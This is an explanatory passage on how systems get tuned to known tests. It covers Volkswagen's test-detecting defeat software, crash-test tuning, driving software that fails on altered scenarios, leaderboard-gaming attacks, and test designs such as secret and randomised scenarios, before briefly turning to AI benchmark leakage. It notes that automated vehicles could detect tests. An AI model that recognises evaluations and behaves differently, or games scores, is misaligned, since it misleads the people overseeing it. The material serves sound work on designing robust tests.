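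Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions value for cars with combustion engines fell by 16 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 1 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the 2018 estimate relies on drivers' logs and the 2023 estimate on the meters. If the logs understated the gap between official and on-road emissions in 2018 by as much as they do now, on-road emissions fell by closer to 5 per cent, still less than a third of the official fall.

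### Software that recognised the test

In most of the CO2 cases, the car ran the same way in the laboratory and on the road, and the difference in results came from the preparation. Volkswagen went further and committed fraud. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm human health. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

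Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, took the engine software apart to see how it worked. The recognition had three stages:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they are within the ranges of an official test, it assumes that a test has begun. Many ordinary journeys also meet these conditions.
2. During the journey, it compares the distance covered with the time elapsed. For each official test cycle it stores an upper and a lower limit, which together form a band around the distance that a car in that test would have covered.
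3. Once the car has left every band, the software rules out a test and changes to the settings for normal driving.

The American city cycle, for instance, covers 17.8 km in 31 minutes, at an average of 34 km/h. A commuter who joins a motorway shortly after leaving home soon leaves that band. Later versions of the software had up to ten bands, some so wide that a single one matched ten known test cycles. For the wide bands, the software also checked the steering. A car on rollers drives straight ahead, so if the driver turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software treated the car as having left the band.

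The software had to detect every test, but it could treat some ordinary driving as a test, because the car would then just run cleanly for a few minutes longer. It therefore treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. General Motors had used a much simpler version of the idea in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine changed its fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The change cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, and the company paid an $11 million fine.

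Contag and colleagues then searched for the Volkswagen mechanism in 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406. The 926 versions came from a repair-shop portal and car-tuning enthusiasts, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common such devices were in cars on the road. They also identified a timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X, and found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code for both manufacturers.

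Running the official test more often would not have exposed the software, because the car performed well under exactly those test conditions. An automated vehicle would have much more information from which to detect a test than an engine controller, because it tracks its position and senses its surroundings.

### Other diesels and the move to road tests

Diesels from manufacturers other than Volkswagen also did badly away from the official test. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* reports measurements on the old official driving cycle, which every manufacturer knew, and on the cycle that later replaced it. The limit was 0.08 grams of NOx per kilometre.

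| How the car controls NOx | Old official cycle | Newer cycle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns exhaust gas to the engine | 0.07 g/km | 0.17 g/km | 2.4 times |
| Stores NOx in a trap | 0.04 g/km | 0.21 g/km | 5.3 times |
| Injects urea into the exhaust | 0.05 g/km | 0.13 g/km | 2.6 times |

Some increase is expected because the newer cycle demands more of the engine. But a harder test alone does not easily explain why the cars with traps were the cleanest group on the known cycle and the dirtiest on the newer one, where five of them emitted between 7 and 15 times the limit. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* concludes that the approval test of the time did not control diesel NOx properly. Cheating and merely tuning engines to the known cycle would both produce this pattern in the averages, so someone has to examine the software to tell which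 a manufacturer did.

Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass the Real Driving Emissions test, which is done on public roads with measuring equipment attached to the car. Road measurements are less exact, so the rules multiply the laboratory limit by a tolerance factor. The factor was first 2.1, then 1.43, and has been 1.1 since September 2023. For a diesel, these changes lowered the road limit from 168 to 88 mg/km.

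The European Commission's researchers have measured the emissions of 117 cars on the road since 2015, using the same method for old and new models. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (Joint Research Centre, 2023) reports that most of the diesels approved before a road test became part of approval emitted far more than the laboratory limits, in some cases several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved with the road test met its limits. Manufacturers had improved their exhaust treatment and made it work in all the conditions that the new rules defined.

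*Experimental assessment addressing EU Real-Driving Emission (RDE)* notes that the road test excludes some altitudes, temperatures and driving styles. The Joint Research Centre followed the official procedure, so its results mainly show that the new cars pass that test.

Roadside measurements provide a more independent check. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) plots the average NOx emissions of cars that drove past remote sensors across Europe between 2013 and 2023. Emissions from newer diesels had fallen almost to the level of petrol cars. The drivers were not following any test procedure, so the improvement had carried over to ordinary traffic. Before that, NOx from new diesels had long been rising even as the limits became stricter.

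The road test covers NOx and particles but not CO2, whose official value still comes from the laboratory. CO2 is also where a sizeable gap remains. The comparison is imperfect, because manufacturers can remove NOx from the exhaust with existing equipment, whereas cutting CO2 means burning less fuel. But it suggests that changing the kind of test achieved more than improving the existing kind.

### The untested side of the car

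Crash tests allow a more direct comparison, because the untested condition can be a mirror image of the tested one. In 2012 IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h with only the driver's-side quarter of its front width. The impact misses most of the structure that would absorb the energy in a broader collision.

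IIHS added the small overlap test because drivers were still dying in frontal crashes even though nearly every new car did well in the older moderate overlap test. Small overlap crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in the moderate overlap test.

Manufacturers responded by strengthening their cars, and many soon earned good ratings. IIHS rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on how well the cabin keeps its shape, the forces on the dummies, and how the belts and airbags hold them. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The other six ranged from acceptable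 to poor.

IIHS then added an official passenger-side test, and a car needed a good or acceptable rating in it to win the institute's highest award for 2018. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported that ten midsize cars earned good ratings in the first round. No car in that round had a structure rated poor or marginal, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), and the remaining work was mainly on airbags and belts.

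Midsize cars may have been better on the passenger side all along, so small SUVs make a fairer comparison. In a later round, five out of seven earned a good passenger-side rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. With samples this small, an improvement from one in seven to at least five in seven would happen by chance about one time in twenty even if nothing had changed. Since 2024, the driver and passenger sides have counted towards a single rating, according to IIHS's *About our tests*.

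Strengthening only the driver's side is better described as a harmless focus on the first thing that needed fixing than as tuning, at least for manufacturers that went on to strengthen the other side. For one that had no intention of doing so until a test required it, tuning would be more accurate. The improvement carried over badly to the passenger's side, which is typical of tuning. However, Mueller argued in an interview with Green Car Reports that quick fixes on the driver's side had been better in the short term than delaying all improvements. Every car on the road has a driver, and the passenger seat is often empty, so it makes sense to start with the driver's side. The reinforcement also protected people in real crashes, unlike specially prepared tyres in an emissions test.

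### Did the tested cars become safer?

The strongest evidence in favour of known tests comes from real crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, drivers of cars rated good in the small overlap test are 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The researchers compared driver deaths with the number of police-recorded frontal crashes, and adjusted for the type and weight of the car and for who was driving.

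A reduction of 12 per cent is large for such a specific test. If small overlap crashes cause about a quarter of driver deaths in frontal crashes, and the stronger structure helped only in those crashes, it must have prevented nearly half of the deaths they cause. It seems at least as likely that the structure also helped in other frontal crashes. If so, engineers working towards a single listed test also improved protection in unlisted crashes.

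Cars with good ratings are probably newer on average and may have better belts and airbags for unrelated reasons, and the adjustments would not fully remove the effect of these differences. The study also covers only drivers, so it does not measure how well passengers were protected on the side that manufacturers had neglected. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a car can become much safer for its driver while protection for the passenger in the next seat improves less.

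The older moderate overlap test has a similar history. When IIHS began it in 1995, most cars earned poor or marginal ratings. Cabins are now much stronger, as IIHS intended, and every car gets a good rating in the original version of the test, so that rating no longer helps buyers choose between cars.

This record is better than the one for fuel consumption, possibly because a crash test destroys a real car under physical conditions much like those of the crash it represents, and the easiest way to pass is often to build a stronger car. In the old fuel test, manufacturers could improve their results more cheaply with better tyres and a well-charged battery than with a better engine.

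### Driving software in altered scenarios

Researchers compare their driving software on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of driving tasks with a common scoring method. In an open-loop benchmark such as nuScenes, the software proposes a path for a recorded drive but never controls the car. In a closed-loop benchmark, the software drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the rest of the drive. Researchers often train systems for CARLA, the most widely used simulator for closed-loop tests, on the same types of scenario they later use for testing.

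In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) examined how much of the resulting success depends on familiarity. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario, such as roadworks in the lane, and the other contains an altered version, for instance with some of the cones missing. The altered routes belong to 17 new scenario classes, including animals in place of pedestrians, cars parked at odd angles, and lanes blocked by hay bales. Seven learned systems drove each route three times. The table shows the share of routes on which each succeeded.

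| System | Known scenarios | Altered scenarios | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned systems' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on altered scenarios, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 was the best of them on known scenarios but did worse than TransFuser++ on altered ones, so a developer who relied on the known scenarios would have picked the wrong system.

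The rule-based expert in the last row hardly lost anything, but it receives exact information from the simulator, and the researchers had extended its rules to handle the new scenarios. Its result therefore shows that the altered routes are solvable, but not that hand-written rules generalise better than learning.

### What the software had learned instead

The size of the drop depended on what the researchers changed. For the four strongest learned systems, they combined the success rate and the benchmark's driving score into one score out of 100. This score fell by 54 per cent on average when the car needed an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as waiting behind a completely blocked road, and by 34 per cent when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. It fell by 7 per cent when the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different. The systems did best when the right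 response was to ignore a distraction, such as a crowd standing safely on the pavement.

Individual scenarios reveal some of the shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so it cannot overlook anything. It scored 100 at standard roadworks but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, apparently because it had learned to change lanes for cones and not for an obstruction. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score dropped from 33 to 0 without it.

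In another scenario, a wall stood across the road, and in four of the five versions it displayed a printed photograph of a road. All four systems' scores fell from about 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, which should not be fooled by a picture because its laser scanner measures distance. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph.

In one of the more ordinary changes, a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead. SimLingo hit them in 87 per cent of runs, often after describing a car or cyclist that was not there. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs like people, than to pigs and crocodiles.

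These failures matter because, in unlisted situations, the EU regulation relies on a vehicle's general ability to avoid anything solid in its path. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that learned systems may lack that ability even when they avoid every obstacle in the standard tests. The four strongest systems scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 when tested with large, plainly visible obstacles that CARLA does not normally contain.

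### How much of the drop is overfitting

A lower score on an altered route may reflect a harder route rather than overfitting. Following a group of pedestrians who stop without warning is more difficult than following a car, and a wall painted like a road is designed to deceive. The roadworks are better evidence of overfitting. Removing a few cones makes the obstruction no larger and no harder to avoid, so the lower score must come from what the software had learned to look for.

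The 22.8 per cent may also underestimate the problem, because even the known scenarios in this study used new routes, chosen to overlap little with CARLA's official ones. Orion's driving score was 77.8 on Bench2Drive, a popular CARLA benchmark, but 53.0 on this study's known scenarios and 51.2 on the altered ones. Most of the drop therefore appeared before the researchers altered the scenarios. The new routes may be harder as well as unfamiliar, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between paired routes.

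These cases are tuning rather than deception, since training on a benchmark's scenarios is common practice and the systems behave the same way whether or not anyone is scoring them. Much of this tuning happens without a deliberate decision. A learning system picks up whatever pattern leads to success in its training scenarios, so if cones always accompany roadworks, it can succeed by responding to the cones alone.

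All seven are research systems that drove in the CARLA simulator, and commercial developers train on far more varied data. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads, but they argue that robust driving in CARLA is necessary, though not sufficient, for robust driving on real roads. Their argument is plausible for obstacles in plain view, but less so for failures that depend on how CARLA draws an object.

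### Systems approved under the UN and EU rules

None of these cases involves a system approved under UN Regulation 157 or the EU's regulation for fully automated vehicles. The emissions cases come closest, because they concern the same industry and the same kind of approval. But the old emissions test prescribed the car's speed for every second, whereas the authority chooses the parameter values for an automated vehicle's track tests and also has it driven in ordinary traffic. These conditions would make it harder for software to recognise a test and change the vehicle's behaviour, as Volkswagen's did, but they would not make it harder to tune a system to the standard targets.

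Market surveillance has also become stricter since the diesel scandal. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, member states and the Commission must test vehicles already in use and check for defeat devices, as the Joint Research Centre describes. Such a check could reveal overfitting in an automated vehicle if it included paired tests. On a track, a standard dummy car could cut in at 14 metres with a closing speed of 40 km/h, and then a trailer with an overhanging load could do the same. If the vehicle braked in time for the dummy but late for the trailer, the testers would have direct evidence of overfitting from a single car.

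## How tuning inflates test results, and which test designs limit it

How much tuning inflates a test result depends on the catalogue's coverage and on how often the vehicle fails in unlisted situations. The listed tests don't measure that failure rate.

### How much of the improvement reaches the road

Overall risk is a weighted average of two failure rates:

overall risk = c·p_in + (1 − c)·p_out

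Here c is coverage, expressed as a share of driving time, p_in is the failure rate in listed situations and p_out the rate in unlisted ones. Suppose that coverage is 90 per cent and that both rates start at 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours. Developers then work on the listed scenarios until p_in is down to 10⁻⁷, while p_out stays where it was. The overall risk is now

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

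The tests show a hundredfold improvement, but overall risk has fallen about ninefold, which is still a large and worthwhile gain. Unlisted situations now account for 92 per cent of the remaining failures, up from 10 per cent, so improving performance on the listed scenarios further would reduce overall risk very little. Even a vehicle that never failed a listed scenario would have an overall risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

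Assuming equal starting rates is optimistic, since developers have usually already practised on the listed situations. If p_out starts at 10⁻⁴ instead, the same hundredfold improvement cuts the overall risk by slightly less than half.

Tuning can also make p_out worse. For example, developers who want the car to pass the manhole-cover test might make the software ignore flat objects, and the car might then fail to brake for a person lying in the road. The table uses the first example again and varies only the unlisted rate after tuning.

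| Unlisted failure rate after tuning | Overall risk per hour | Compared with before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (unchanged) | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 times lower |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 times lower |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 times lower |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | About 1 per cent higher |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.01 × 10⁻⁵ | Twice as high |

The test results are identical in all five rows. At 90 per cent coverage, the unlisted rate has to get about ten times worse before tuning does net harm, and at 99 per cent coverage about a hundred times worse.

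### Picking the best of many versions

A score can also rise when the software hasn't improved. Suppose a team builds 25 versions, each of which would pass 90 per cent of all cut-ins. The team tries them on the same 100 test scenarios and keeps the one with the best score, which will average about 95 per cent. Each version has a 6 per cent chance of scoring at least 95, so there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one of the 25 will. On 100 new scenarios, the chosen version would average 90 per cent.

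This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. In practice, versions of the same software tend to fail in the same scenarios, so their scores differ less by chance. A larger test also reduces chance differences. With 1,000 scenarios, the best of the 25 would average just under 92 percent.

Reporting only the best of many attempts is a well-known cause of overfitting (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*). It is easy to correct for if the team settles its list of versions before seeing any results.

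### Learning from the score

The correction no longer works once developers use each result to decide what to try next, as engineers normally do. They can then fit the software to a test set without seeing any of its scenarios.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how repeated testing can inflate a score by describing an attack on competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where entrants predict hidden answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them on each answer. Each set kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions against 4,000 hidden answers produce a score of about 61 per cent. On any other data, the method does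 no better than chance. A developer who makes small random changes to driving software and keeps whatever raises the score is doing much the same thing, perhaps without realising it.

Ordinary data analysis can go wrong in the same way. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. They built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out records because they had used those records to choose the attributes.

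Their remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Applied to driving software, it would work like this:

1. The organiser runs each new version on public practice scenarios and on held-out ones.
2. If the two pass rates differ by less than a threshold, the developer sees only the practice result.
3. If they differ by more, the developer sees the held-out result with a small random error added, and the organiser deducts one from a fixed budget.
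4. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

The organiser also adds random noise to the threshold. If the threshold is about 3 points and a version passes 97 per cent of the practice scenarios and 96 per cent of the held-out ones, the organiser reports 97 per cent. If it passes 99 per cent of the practice scenarios but only 91 per cent of the held-out ones, the organiser reports a figure near 91 per cent. Developers therefore learn very little about the held-out scenarios unless they have overfitted to the practice ones.

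Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out, however the developer chooses the versions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them use up budget. But for 100 versions, a margin of 5 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten, the proof requires about 55 million held-out scenarios. In the experiment with random labels, 10,000 records were enough to prevent overfitting, although the settings were too weak for the proof to apply.

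The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own mechanism, is simpler. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of 2 points and a previous best of 90, a version that scores 91.3 still shows as 90, and one that scores 92.6 shows as 92, the nearest multiple of the step. The developer therefore never sees the small fluctuations that the majority-vote attack exploits. A score can rise by 2 points at most 50 times, which also limits how much anyone can learn about the test set.

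The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, which stays close to the true performance of the best version submitted. For k submissions and n test cases, the error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard under attack, the error grows like √(k/n). In a simulated attack, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder stayed nearly accurate. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in an honest contest.

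A developer with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a supplier sells the same driving software to four carmakers, and each carmaker gets its own scores, an authority would need about four times as many held-out scenarios. The authority would do better to count attempts per software product than per applicant.

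Both mechanisms are practical only in simulation. For 100 submissions and a total margin of 5 points, the Ladder's proof requires hundreds of thousands of scenarios. At a minute per run, testing each version would take two to three days on 100 computers. Both mechanisms also assume that the held-out scenarios are a fair sample of the situations that matter. If none of them includes a loose horse, even an accurate score doesn't measure how the vehicle responds to one.

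### Random values within a listed scenario

A track test allows dozens of runs, not thousands, so testers need other ways to keep developers from predicting the details. The simplest is to draw the exact values at random. Authorities already choose the values under UN Regulation 157. Euro NCAP, which rates driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, has included random selection in its ratings since January 2026. Carmakers care about these ratings because they matter to buyers.

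Euro NCAP's technical manager, Adriano Palao, explained the change in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* (2025). He said small changes to a test, such as an extra car next to the target, had a tremendous effect on some systems. Euro NCAP concluded that some manufacturers were optimising for its tests rather than for real traffic, though Palao said others had a thorough approach. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes cars that did well in the standard test but much worse when testers put a few traffic cones beside the road or partly hid the pedestrian. This research was exploratory and the published comparison covers only four cars, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

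For each scenario, Euro NCAP now defines a grid of speeds and impact points. The scenario in which a car ahead brakes used to have four test cases and now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact points. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), the manufacturer predicts the result for every cell of the grid, and the laboratory checks a random selection, usually three cells in the standard range and two in a harder extended range. The laboratory also draws one "robustness layer" per scenario at random and adds it to the standard-range tests. In one layer, the pedestrian starts 25 per cent closer. In another, a person who isn't watching the target replaces the steering robot.

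The random checks discourage manufacturers from exaggerating their predictions. If a manufacturer backs a prediction only with its own claim and fails one of three checks, it keeps 67 per cent of the standard-range score, and if it fails two, it gets nothing. But with only three checks, a manufacturer that exaggerates one cell in five has about an even chance of passing them all.

The incentive is also limited because robustness layers account for only about 10 per cent of the score in this part of the rating. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can still earn a moderate to good rating with little robustness, and they expect the layers' share of the score to rise in later versions. They also concede that the programme is "not fully independent" for rain, low sun and unusual clothing, where Euro NCAP relies mostly on the manufacturer's own driving data.

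Testing with random values takes a lot of track time. Based on the protocol's numbers, frontal collisions alone need roughly 140 verification runs per car, before any repeats, and those runs cover only a small part of the grid.

Drawing test values at random protects against fitting to exact numbers, but not against fitting to the type of scenario. Suppose developers have tuned a car to brake for a cyclist who crosses at exactly 15 km/h. A few random draws between 10 and 20 km/h will probably expose this. If the developers instead train on the whole range, the car passes and is better at avoiding cyclists who cross in front of it. But varying the cyclist's speed within that range would not reveal whether the software has learned to look for a cyclist on a straight path and would miss a child on a scooter who turns back halfway.

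In the risk formula, random values give a more accurate estimate of p_in but no estimate of p_out. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out even the robustness-layer variations in advance, so the manufacturer can practise all of them, though it doesn't know which one it will get.

### Secret scenarios

To learn about p_out, an authority has to use types of scenario that the developer doesn't expect. It could write 50 of them, keep them secret, and compare each vehicle's results on them with its results on listed scenarios of similar difficulty, much as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with their altered routes.

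Kaggle has long done something similar by holding back part of each test set for the final ranking. In the photo competition, 3,600 cases determined the public scores and 8,400 the final ones. The two sets of scores differed by no more than chance would explain, which was good evidence that the entrants had not overfitted. Secret tests can therefore provide evidence that developers have not overfitted, as well as detect when they have.

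Secret scenarios become less secret with each use, because the manufacturer's engineers will usually be at the track to see them. If an authority draws five of its 50 secret scenarios for each approval, about 65 per cent of them will be known to somebody in the industry after ten approvals. To keep the set secret, the authority has to replace the five used scenarios with new ones after each approval. This takes skilled staff, and the new scenarios have to match the old ones in difficulty.

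Secret scenarios also measure only the part of p_out that the authority's staff can imagine, and the staff are likelier to think of the scooter and the horse than of something much stranger.

### Regular renewal

The longer a test stays the same, the more time developers have to tune their vehicles to it, as the old European fuel-consumption test showed. Euro NCAP plans to renew its protocols every three years (Euro NCAP, 2025).

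Renewal adds new types of scenario, so it can expose weaknesses that random values can't. But the new scenarios rarely surprise manufacturers, who need years to develop a car and expect to see new requirements well in advance. Palao and colleagues present this predictability as an advantage of their phased approach. By the time a new test takes effect, developers have already begun fitting their systems to it.

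An authority can still get some evidence from renewal by running a new test, on the day it is published, on cars that are already on sale. Their manufacturers had no chance to prepare, so for those cars it is a held-out test. IIHS did this when it ran passenger-side crash tests on small SUVs before that test became official.

Each renewal also makes results harder to compare over time, because a score of 80 under the new rules may reflect better or worse performance than an 80 under the old ones. An authority can keep some tests unchanged as a common reference, but developers will know those tests best.

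### Searching for failures

An independent tester can also search for each vehicle's weak points instead of working from a list. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the other road users in a simulator. It gains points for causing a crash and loses points for behaviour that is improbable in real traffic. Over many runs, it finds increasingly plausible ways to make the vehicle fail. Vehicles with different weaknesses will face different tests, so developers have no fixed set of cases to tune for.

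Such a search shows how a vehicle can fail, but not how often it would. For that, testers can use importance sampling. Like TNO's StreetWise method, it allows them to concentrate on dangerous cases and correct for this afterwards, here by giving each result a weight:

weight = frequency in traffic / frequency in the tests

Suppose 1 per cent of cut-ins are severe, and the vehicle crashes in 5 per cent of those and in no others. In 1,000 random tests, the tester would see about ten severe cut-ins and probably no crash. If half the tests are severe cases instead, there are 500 of them and about 25 crashes. The tester weights each crash by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 2,000 cut-ins, which is the true rate. The tester has far more evidence for this estimate than random tests would provide.

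The method can mislead if the tester is wrong about which cases are dangerous. If the vehicle handles slow, gentle cut-ins badly, for example, the tester will have run fewer of those tests and may report a rate that is much too low. A more cautious approach is to run more tests on demanding types of scenario but sample realistically within each type, as Myers and Saigol propose for the MUSICC database.

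Searches for failures need a simulation of the vehicle's own software, which the manufacturer usually has to supply, and someone has to confirm on a track that the failures are real. They can only test what the simulator can vary. Developers can run the same search before they apply for approval. This is mostly welcome, because fixing the failures it finds is closer to honest engineering than practising a list of known scenarios.

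### Limits on retries

Every additional attempt gives a weak vehicle another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a vehicle would fail 20 per cent of the concrete scenarios in a family and has to pass ten chosen at random. Its chance of passing all ten is 11 per cent. If the manufacturer can apply ten times with the same software, the chance of passing at least once is about 68 per cent.

Some retries are reasonable, since a gust of wind or a badly timed dummy can spoil a run. Euro NCAP's rule is a sensible compromise. If a car misses its predicted result in a verification test without a robustness layer, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

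| Chance of success in a single run | No reruns | Two reruns, must pass both | Two reruns, must pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 49% |

The rule rescues most reliable cars from bad luck and helps unreliable ones much less than a rule that required only one success.

Limiting attempts works best when feedback is also limited. Kaggle restricts how often entrants can submit and rounds the scores, but Blum and Hardt showed that rounding to five decimal places offers no real protection. With 4,000 test cases, the rounding would have to be coarser than about 1.6 percentage points to help.

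Withholding feedback has a serious drawback for vehicles, because engineers need to know exactly what happened in a failed test to fix the car. If a car hits a child-sized dummy in a secret test, it would be irresponsible to tell its engineers only that it failed. The authority can give them the full details, retire that scenario, and judge the repair on new ones.

### Waymo's doubts about track tests

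Waymo's researchers tried Euro NCAP's tests and some of NHTSA's on their own vehicle, and concluded that the tests don't transfer to fully automated vehicles without changes. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems Using Current ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, reports that most of the tests never produced the danger they were meant to create.

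In one test, a child dummy ran out from behind parked cars. The vehicle's sensors detected the dummy while it was still stationary, and the vehicle slowed down. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction shown ahead on its map. To produce the intended emergency, the team parked more vehicles in the way, blocked the view under them, covered the track's signs, and deleted part of the junction and a stop sign from the map. In a cut-in test, they reduced the gap from 7.5 to 3 metres. The vehicle avoided contact in every run.

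The results suggest that such a vehicle would pass everywhere in ranges designed for assistance systems, so testing it at random values within them would reveal little. Unlike an ordinary car, an automated vehicle may also need a detailed map of the test track, and whoever makes that map can influence the result. Schnelle and colleagues warn of deliberate tampering and of maps that distort the test by accident. They add that passing unmodified tests could create false confidence.

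Their other objections are practical. Testers can't easily time a dummy's movements if the vehicle keeps changing its own speed. The soft target car could not repeatedly brake harder than 0.5 g without damaging its wheels, and the team calculated that none of the car-to-car tests had a high potential for severe injury. A software update can also make earlier results obsolete.

Waymo has an interest in this argument. The researchers recommend simulation and road driving instead, and their example to follow is Waymo's own programme, which is harder for an outsider to check than a car on a track. A careful driver should slow down early, so a test that never becomes critical still shows something useful. But they are right that such a test leaves the vehicle's emergency reactions untested. An authority could have the map made through the manufacturer's normal process and freeze it before drawing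 the tests. It could also focus track tests on surprises that early caution can't prevent, such as a load falling from a lorry.

### Objections to unpredictable tests

Manufacturers and authorities have reason to worry about tests that nobody can predict. A laboratory can repeat such a test as exactly as any other if it records the values it drew, although the usual complaint is that these tests are hard to repeat. Euro NCAP allows the tested car to be at most 1 km/h too fast and, in most tests, 5 cm off its line. It also accepts a difference of 2 km/h in impact speed when it checks a prediction.

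The need for repeatability restricts what testers can vary. Fog and low sun, for instance, are hard to produce on demand. Palao and colleagues had to leave out some of the variations they had explored, partly because laboratories could not reproduce them reliably. The variations that remain are therefore the ones that are easier to reproduce, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

Luck in which tests are drawn is a harder problem, and one that a fixed list avoids. An authority can reduce it by drawing the same number of tests from each level of difficulty, or by giving every applicant in the same month the same draw. It can't remove luck altogether, and for rare failures even huge numbers of tests leave room for dispute. Myers and Saigol consider a limit of one serious crash in ten million simulated runs. After ten million runs, neither zero crashes nor two would show whether a vehicle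 meets that limit. The rules therefore have to state in advance whether a vehicle passes when its results are inconclusive.

A manufacturer might also go to court if it loses an approval because of a scenario it had never heard of. Myers and Saigol argue that the criteria for passing must be fair, clear, objective and transparent. Secret tests can meet these requirements if the standard is public and only the cases are secret. For example, the rule that a vehicle must not hit a cyclist in plain view applies whether or not the manufacturer knows where the cyclist will come from. A 2024 UN working document included random selection among its principles for testing automated vehicles, according to DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024).

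The authority still has to show that it didn't pick the tests to make a particular applicant fail. It can do this by first publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. After the decision, it shows the manufacturer the scenarios it used, and an independent auditor checks that the full list matches the code.

Secret scenarios will still leak through laboratory staff, suppliers or engineers who change jobs. An authority can watch for leaks by mixing newly written scenarios with older secret ones of similar difficulty. If vehicles start to do much better on the older ones, developers have probably seen them, and the authority should publish those scenarios and write new ones.

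## Overfitting to public benchmarks in AI models

Secret driving scenarios leak when people talk about them, but tests for AI language models can leak without that, because developers train the models on text from the internet, where researchers publish most of the tests.

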